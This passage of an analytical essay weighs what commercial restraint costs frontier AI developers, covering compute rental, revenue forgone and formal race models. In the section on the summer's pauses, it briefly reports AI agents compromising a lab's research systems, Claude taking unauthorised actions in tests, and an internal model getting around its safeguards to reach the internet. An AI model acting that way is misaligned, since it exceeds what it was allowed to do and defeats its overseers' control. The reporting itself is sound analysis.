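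Three months after the Anthropic lease, xAI was almost level with the leading developers, though few of its original researchers were left. It still had part of Colossus 2 to train on, and SpaceX could afford to buy a company whose customers were programmers. A start-up in Inflection's position would have had neither advantage.

SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September at the same price, with better coding scores. But Franzen (2026) warned in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* that the model used so many tokens that a finished job could cost more than its low price would lead buyers to expect. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's revised, harder index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next, so Grok ranked seventh at best. According to Ramp's figures, though, more businesses were paying for Grok that month.

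In November Musk told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) relays in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. He reportedly said that what a chip earns matters more than a model's test scores, and that a company unable to cover the cost of its chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He also reportedly renamed the SpaceX AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*). SpaceX also gave less priority to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

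Under the original lease, Anthropic paid about $46,000 a year for each chip. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that Colossus 1 held about 220,000 chips in May. If xAI had earned all its 2025 non-advertising revenue on that many chips, each would have brought in roughly $6,200. This comparison understates what Grok's chips could earn, because chips used for training earn nothing at first, but a sevenfold difference still gives an owner a strong reason to lease chips out.

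SpaceX's rentals have kept growing. In September its finance chief put them at $41.1 billion a year, after another customer agreed to pay $1.11 billion a month (ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026)). Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, or about $9.3 billion over three months, which is nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

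A developer with low revenue can lose compute even when its owner has plenty of cash, because each chip it uses could earn more if rented to a competitor. A developer that stopped selling a lucrative capability might also be tempted to rent out its chips. SpaceX is still spending heavily on data centres, however, and can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic and Google with 90 days' notice. Its customers can leave on the same terms. In *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Ehsan (2026) considers this the main weakness of the rental business.

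### Developers with another source of money

Google and Meta show how much a second business protects a developer. Google's parent company had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, and Meta's was about $200 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users when it came out in April 2025. A start-up might have struggled to raise money after that, but Meta hired a new research team and its capital expenditure for the year was about $72 billion. In October 2026, its Muse Wonder model had the best score on one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests.

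DeepSeek had a similar advantage on a smaller scale. A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early research, so it could publish its models without first finding customers. That made business harder for 01.AI, which depended on sales. Microsoft, Amazon and Google likewise used money from their older businesses to hire teams from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

For companies with outside income, the link between AI revenue and compute is weak, at least for a few years. Google's shareholders might object if it stopped selling a dangerous capability, but Google would not have to persuade new investors that its AI business would recover. Companies with outside income can still be impatient for returns, though. By July 2026, Meta was reportedly in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, so it too was considering what its chips could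 earn elsewhere.

### Living behind the frontier

A company can fall behind the frontier and survive. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere have spent years selling models that trail the best American ones. Many of their customers are governments, banks and manufacturers that want to run a model on their own machines or avoid depending on an American supplier. Mistral's annual revenue run-rate was reportedly about $400 million in early 2026, and Cohere's about $240 million at the end of 2025. Their combined run-rate is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's in the third quarter.

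Mistral has used this income and money from investors, including €1.7 billion in September 2025, to keep training large models. It announced Large 4 in October 2026, and Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, describe it as equal to Chinese models. If so, Mistral was only some months behind the frontier, with a small fraction of the leaders' revenue. Investors were evidently still willing to back a developer with hardly any sales. Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips from July 2026, a few months before it released its flagship model.

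Anthropic could not easily shrink into a company like Mistral, because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, which Mistral never did. Anthropic's compute commitments are about 3,000 times as large as the future payments that Stability's suppliers agreed to forgive. A supplier might renegotiate with a customer of that size to avoid a default, but Anthropic would have much less control over how far it shrank.

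### None of them chose restraint

These companies ran short of revenue because they had no popular product, gave their product away, or sold a model that was worse or no cheaper than a rival's. None ran short because it had refused to sell something dangerous. The cases are therefore evidence that a developer with almost no revenue is in danger, but much weaker evidence about a developer that gives up some of a large income. The six start-ups' combined yearly revenue is less than $60 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $11 million of revenue cannot pay for a $100 million training run, while Anthropic could lose a tenth of its sales and still pay for many such runs.

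Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Poor models lose customers, so a company with bad researchers or bad management will have low revenue and fall further behind, even if neither causes the other. xAI's staff had begun to leave before it rented out its chips. It rented them out partly because it could not use them well, so the dates of the leases don't show that renting out compute caused it to fall behind.

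The choice of cases also distorts the record. A list of failures leaves out developers that earned very little and later succeeded, such as Moonshot and the Anthropic of 2023, so it makes low revenue look more dangerous than it was. But many smaller developers probably closed without a large company wanting their staff, and hardly anyone reported on them.

Investors might also treat a deliberate sacrifice differently from a failure to find customers. They should be more forgiving of a developer that has stopped selling a successful product, because it can start again, whereas Inflection never had a successful business to resume. But they might also worry that the managers would make more sacrifices as the models grew more dangerous. The failed start-ups offer no evidence on which reaction would be stronger, because their investors never had to make that judgement.

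## What happened to developers that turned revenue down?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each turned away customers, shelved products or slowed their research, and all three are still at the frontier. A developer can evidently survive modest restraint. But these companies mostly gave up small lines of business or lost a few months, and none has given up coding capabilities.

### Products Anthropic did not sell

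Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. "Core Views on AI Safety" explains that the company used the model for safety research first because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, when public models had nearly caught up. By then ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users.

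OpenAI's run-rate revenue reached $2 billion in 2023, while Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million. If a head start had won Anthropic a tenth of OpenAI's business, its revenue would have been about $200 million a year, roughly five times the actual figure. That estimate may be too high, since Anthropic had few chips for serving the public. Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that the decision to hold back its chatbot was probably right but not clear-cut. The decision delayed the race to sell chatbots by a few months at most, because OpenAI started it anyway. OpenAI has led the consumer market ever since.

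Giving up advertising is a smaller loss. In February 2026, as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude, arguing that they would create a reason to serve advertisers instead of users. Meta earns about $57 a year from each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its apps daily. If Anthropic earned that much from each of its 40 million smaller customers, it would take in about $2.3 billion a year, or 3 per cent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, would give up far more by making the same promise.

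Anthropic also has no image or video generator. In a June 2026 interview that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, Amodei said selling to businesses fits the company's values better because it avoids competing for consumers with addictive, low-quality content. Midjourney, a leading image generator, has yearly revenue of $300 million to $500 million by outside estimates, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's. Staying out of this market also saves chips and staff, so Anthropic might have made the same choice even if it had no safety concerns.

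### Customers Anthropic turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the state and that they could use Claude to help China's own developers. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million.

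That was around 5 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which was growing quickly. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* gives run-rates of $3 billion in May 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July. At that pace, Anthropic needed about 12 days to replace $300 million. But according to Fortune, it expected to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in, so its investors were in effect paying for the ban. They had put in $13 billion days before Anthropic announced it, and they more than doubled the company's valuation the following February.

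The ban did not stop all Chinese use of Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of creating about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Fudan University, the agreement made Claude the first frontier model allowed on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused. The government then banned Claude from federal agencies and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can also drive away defence contractors.

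TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* recounts that OpenAI soon replaced Anthropic on the classified networks, though Altman says OpenAI's agreement rests on the same two principles. Some of the damage to Anthropic came from the quarrel rather than the refusal. Semafor reports that a leaked memo, in which Amodei called Trump a petty dictator, encouraged officials to carry out their threat.

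Anthropic's finance chief warned in a March court filing that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Its annualized revenue still rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. Some investors complained that Amodei would not take advice about the conflict, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), but others bought shares in May at a $965 billion valuation.

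The dispute could still become expensive. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

### Four months without selling Mythos

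Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint was probably withholding its best model in the first half of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, relays Amodei's account that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Claude Mythos Preview. The model found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser alone.

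Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lost revenue is hard to estimate. Judging by its announced run-rates, Anthropic earned roughly $10 billion between mid-February and the end of May. If a general release had raised sales by a tenth, the delay cost about $1 billion. But Anthropic was already turning away demand because it had too few chips, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers. The shortage also gave it a commercial reason to ration an expensive model.

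Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though its best model was not on general sale. Its older models were evidently good enough for most customers, and no rival took advantage of the gap quickly enough to stop its growth. But by October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Delaying the release gave defenders time to repair their software, but it could not stop the ability from spreading for long.

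Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of the general release because the Trump administration had placed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). That loss of sales was involuntary, so it is not evidence about restraint, but it shows that a developer can also lose revenue by releasing a model the government considers dangerous.

### What OpenAI and Google shelved

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the public, mainly because it gave false and offensive answers. Google's head of AI told staff in December 2022 that a large company had to be more careful than a start-up. Google also had a business reason for caution, since a chatbot might draw people away from the search ads that earned most of its income. After ChatGPT's success, Google rushed out a rival, Bard. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February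 2023, after people noticed a mistake in a Bard advertisement. Google took about two years to return to the frontier, and a company without its advertising profits might never have done so.

Google has also turned down military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. According to internal emails, the work could have grown to $250 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of Google's revenue. Palantir took over much of the project and now has a Maven contract worth up to nearly $1.3 billion. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

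OpenAI previewed a voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, in March 2024 but withheld it from general release because people could use it for impersonation. ElevenLabs, a start-up that sold voice cloning throughout this period, reached annual recurring revenue of about $330 million by the end of 2025. Even taking all of that business would have added less than 2 per cent to OpenAI's revenue.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, a popular video app launched only six months earlier. This was its best-known cancellation, and it had little to do with safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, and OpenAI wanted to use its chips for coding and business products. Similarly, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes how Altman declared a "code red" and delayed advertising and a personal assistant so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Also in March,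 OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, partly because staff and investors worried about harm and partly to concentrate on its main products.

A company that closes a product to free chips expects to earn more by using them elsewhere. Sora's closure was therefore an attempt to speed up the flywheel, and counting it as restraint would understate the cost of restraint.

### Pauses after the summer's accidents

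In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its own research systems. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks, on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

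In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it kept to the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had already stopped some training for several weeks, after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused new product features and reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

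These pauses did no visible commercial damage. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. A short pause also frees computers for other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes from OpenAI's own data that its compute "moved rather than stopped". The precautions that followed may cost more than the pause because they continue. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*.

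But the two leading developers slowed down at about the same time, so neither could take much advantage of the other's slowdown. What happened that summer was closer to a test of a common rule than of one developer holding back alone.

### Is six weeks a long delay?

On November 30 Amodei announced three further steps, which Anthropic took without waiting for its rivals:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related projects. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,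 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Anthropic calls this an experiment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It still sells its existing models, so the pause costs it nothing until it has a new one ready.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

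Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could halve that lead. The forecasters were asking when AI would become dangerous, which depends much less on when a single training run starts.

During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods, and more chips arrive. If effective compute, which accounts for both, doubles every 3.7 months, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 30 per cent more of it. The model Anthropic begins training in January should therefore be better than the one it would have begun in November. The company recovers most of the lost time, but its researchers go without the new model's help for a while.

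The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it sounds shorter, because it would keep Anthropic's best research tool out of use after every major advance. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the rule as AI took over more of the research, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The two views of the pretraining delay also imply different costs. By the earlier estimate of 8 per cent of revenue for each month of lag, a lasting six-week lag would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion a year, while a three-day lag would cost about $0.5 billion. If Lifland's group is right that Anthropic can recover most of the time, the delay costs little and adds little safety, because Anthropic hardly slows down. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected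 a heavy loss.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks of the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Lotz notes that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. If that delay lasted about as long as Anthropic's, the gap between the two companies may not have changed much.

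### How much did restraint cost?

| Decision | Revenue at stake | Compared with the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays its first chatbot, 2022–23 | Perhaps $200 million a year | About five times its 2023 revenue |
| Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled customers, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars a year | Around 5% |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | About $100 million a year, plus frightened customers | Under 1%, plus an unknown amount |
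| Anthropic carries no advertising, 2026 | Perhaps $2.3 billion a year | About 3% |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Perhaps $1 billion in total | About 10% for three and a half months |
| Google leaves Project Maven, 2018 | Up to $250 million a year | About 0.2% |
| OpenAI withholds voice cloning, 2024 | Up to $330 million a year | Under 2% |

Apart from the 2022 chatbot, no decision in the table put more than about a tenth of a company's revenue at stake, unless Anthropic lost far more customers over the Pentagon dispute than its growth suggests. Coding probably brings in much more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. The company sold coding capabilities throughout, and income from programmers helped make up for the revenue it turned down elsewhere.

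Fast growth also made these losses easy to absorb. A company that grows tenfold in a year replaces a 5 per cent loss in about eight days. One that grows 20 per cent a year needs more than three months, and may have to dismiss staff or renegotiate contracts in the meantime. Even the fast-growing company remains 5 per cent smaller than it would have been, though nobody can see the revenue it missed.

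The timing of a delay may matter more than its length. Anthropic and Google both held back chatbots shortly before a mass market formed, and OpenAI has kept most of that market. Mythos also came out late, but Anthropic already had thousands of business customers in that product's market and kept growing. A developer could therefore lose much more by delaying the first product of a new kind than by delaying an improvement to an existing one.

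Companies also choose which sacrifices to make, and prefer those they can afford. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially. They included delaying Mythos, refusing Chinese-controlled customers, supporting California's AI safety law and giving 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. The stock would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, far more than any of the lost revenue. But giving shares away dilutes the owners' stakes without reducing the money available for chips.

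Calvin's own list included Anthropic's enormous compute deals, its in-house chip team and the pause commitment it dropped in February. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, some of the nine are weaker evidence of what the company would give up voluntarily.

### Does caution win customers?

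Restraint would cost less if it also attracted business. Amodei writes that customers and job candidates sometimes push rivals to copy Anthropic's careful practices. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, goes further, claiming that Anthropic's legal form, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. But the page also cites survey data giving Claude 42 to 54 per cent of businesses' coding work, against about 21 per cent for OpenAI, so Claude's coding ability, rather than Anthropic's reputation, could explain much of the company's success.

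The clearest evidence comes from consumers. During the February 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic advertised its refusal to carry ads. Claude's daily users then rose by 11 per cent, according to BNP Paribas figures published by CNBC. A few weeks later, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon angered some of its customers. Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295 per cent while Claude climbed to second place in Apple's App Store. However, that increase was measured from one day to the next, and people who deleted the free app may never have paid for it.

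Subscriptions rose from about 17 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 to 20 per cent in the first half of 2026. If their share had stayed at 17 per cent, the company would have earned about $0.4 billion less from them. That is a rough estimate of what public goodwill might have been worth, but many people subscribe for Claude Code or Cowork, so the true figure is probably lower.

The share of Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic's products more than doubled between October 2025 and April 2026. The label the government gave Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute therefore probably did not frighten away most buyers. The increase does not show that buyers admired Anthropic's refusal, because Claude's coding tools were also improving quickly.

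Some evidence suggests that caution drives customers away. Amodei admits that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason not to buy Claude. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach thinks it most likely that safety will remain a competitive constraint. Dubach adds that similar policies at other developers may reflect pressure from regulators, so they do not prove that Anthropic's example changed the market.

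Customers are probably more willing to pay for caution that protects them than for caution that protects others. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its data secure and resists hackers. It gains much less when its supplier holds back its best model for four months to protect the public, and it may lose if a competitor buys a stronger model elsewhere. A developer that stopped offering coding capabilities would be asking its customers to accept caution that mainly protects others, and to go elsewhere for the work they value most.

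## What do formal models say about one developer's restraint?

No frontier developer has given up anything as valuable as coding, so there is no past case that shows how rivals would react. Economists have tried to predict this with mathematical models of AI races. In most of them, one developer's restraint makes the world somewhat safer but leaves that developer worse off, and a rule that applies to all developers improves safety much more. But these models leave out the flywheel, because developers in them can't use revenue to buy compute.

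### Skimping on safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. If there is a disaster, everyone receives 0.

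Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing safety slightly below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to win can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e*.

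With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader instead insists on 0.8, the follower wins the race with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster falls to about 40 per cent, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3, while the follower's triples.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other. A team that doesn't know how far behind it is can't tell how much safety it would have to sacrifice to win.

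These teams cannot buy capability, so the model has no place for money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute a developer spends on performance *p* and safety *s*, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents β and α measure how much extra compute helps performance and safety respectively, while θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so an *s* of 4 means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster are 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. It pays for its compute whether it wins or loses, and a disaster harms every developer.

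Doubling both amounts of compute multiplies a developer's odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling the compute lowers the odds from 4 to 1 (80 per cent) to about 2.8 to 1 (74 per cent). If θ is 0.5 instead, it raises them to about 4.8 to 1 (83 per cent). Developers buy less compute when it costs more, so a higher price makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

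In the model, a small price discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely. A very large discount makes it less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Helping the developer that fears disaster more can also backfire if its less worried rival neglects safety to keep up. A careful developer that lost some compute through restraint might therefore reduce the pressure on a careless rival. This weakens the argument that a careful company protects the world by staying at the frontier, though the result depends heavily on the parameter values chosen.

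### Three developers and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among inference, capability research and safety research. Its capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

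φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^0.5

where *K* is the developer's total compute and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. The factor φ(*F*) grows tenfold over the period, because better models help with research. The exponent of 0.5 means that a developer needs four times as much research compute to double its speed.

Total compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more machines when it reaches each later stage. If it cuts its research share from 50 to 25 per cent, it finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

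Each month that a powerful model is in use adds some danger, and so does each step towards a stronger one. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and slower progress gives it more time to do so. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. If they avoid one, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. The monthly figure is close to the earlier estimate that a month of lag costs a developer 8 per cent of its revenue, although that estimate measures revenue, not odds of winning.

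| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share that maximises the three developers' combined value. That value excludes the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else, so even shareholders who cared only about their own money would prefer the rule to the race.

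To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger from each month, before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the industry only 0.25 per cent of its value through discounting, so the industry accepts it for an equally small reduction in hazard. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent. About 0.5 points of the difference come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because a developer that speeds up endangers all three companies but counts only its own possible loss. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

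These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. The model therefore assumes the 18 months and calculates the 69. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule sets the research share at 0.72 per cent, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months by Gan's formula.

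The results depend heavily on how much a head start is worth. If it were worth half as much, the developers would put 8 per cent of their compute into research without any rule and take 29 months. If it were worth twice as much, they would put all the compute they could into research and finish in under 15 months. Evidence that two companies have shared the AI market, with the lead changing hands, therefore suggests that a developer would lose less by restraint than it would in a winner-take-most market.

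### When only one of them slows down

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The table lists these results alongside lags and chances of winning that follow from Gan's equations.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Its lag behind them | Its chance of the prize | Probability of catastrophe | If all three had to follow the same limit |
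|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | none | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 months | 15% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 months | 1% | 57% | 6% |

In the strictest case, the rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The restrained developer has almost no chance of winning the prize.

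Restraint by one developer looks better when measured by cumulative hazard, achieving about 41 per cent of the common rule's reduction. It would achieve a third if the developer's rivals ignored it, so their response adds a little. But the overall probability of a catastrophe remains high because the two rivals can still cause one by themselves.

In the strictest case, Gan's payoff formula gives the restrained developer an expected value about a fifth lower, while each rival's more than doubles. Cutting research to 10 per cent lowers the developer's expected value by only about 1 per cent, because a better chance of avoiding catastrophe almost makes up for a worse chance of winning. If there is no catastrophe, however, its business will be worth about 23 per cent less than if it had raced. An investor who ignored the danger would therefore see a much larger loss than a manager who took it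 seriously. That difference depends on the assumed 75 per cent, which is probably far above what most investors believe.

When one developer holds back, its rivals may not slow down at all. Each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but another month of head start may also improve its odds by more than before. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, so rivals ignore a very small slowdown and respond only to larger ones.

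### Will the rivals join in?

A developer loses less from slowing down if it persuades its rivals to follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this as two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

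The outcome depends on how the danger from racing, λ, compares with two thresholds, both of which depend on *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms will not keep to a safe pace permanently, because each would profit from racing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, the firms will not race permanently, because a leader gains by slowing briefly even against a rival that never slows. Between the thresholds, either racing or a safe pace can last.

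In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the first firm must resume racing too, and it ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. If the rival slows once they are level, the first firm ends up about 7 per cent better off, by the same formulas. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will join in is at least roughly one in six.

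Pacing works less well if firms can hide what they are developing. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival can respond, so pacing becomes harder to sustain as the delay between developing a model and releasing it grows. Anthropic's postponed training run posed a similar problem, because OpenAI could not easily tell how much to slow in return.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms whose decision to stop is permanent. When the danger is high compared with the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster. They may also do so if each suspects that the other would never stop, and they always do when there is very little trust. Faster detection can even do harm at first,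 because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

Executives have described the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh cite a January 2026 discussion at the World Economic Forum in which Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought a pause would be right if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to make enforceable.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as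 well try to win.

The same account is more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint. If a company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can benefit. Gan's condition suggests this depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. Rivals may also doubt Anthropic's next promise to pause, because it has already dropped one.

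### Compute that arrives regardless

In Gan's model, a developer's compute keeps doubling every six months even if it slows down, falls years behind or has little chance of winning the prize. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same assumption to show that a developer who waits a year can then follow its original schedule, exactly one year late, with an eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half. It needs a smaller share because its compute quadrupled during the wait. If falling revenue had kept its compute from growing that year, it would still need half.

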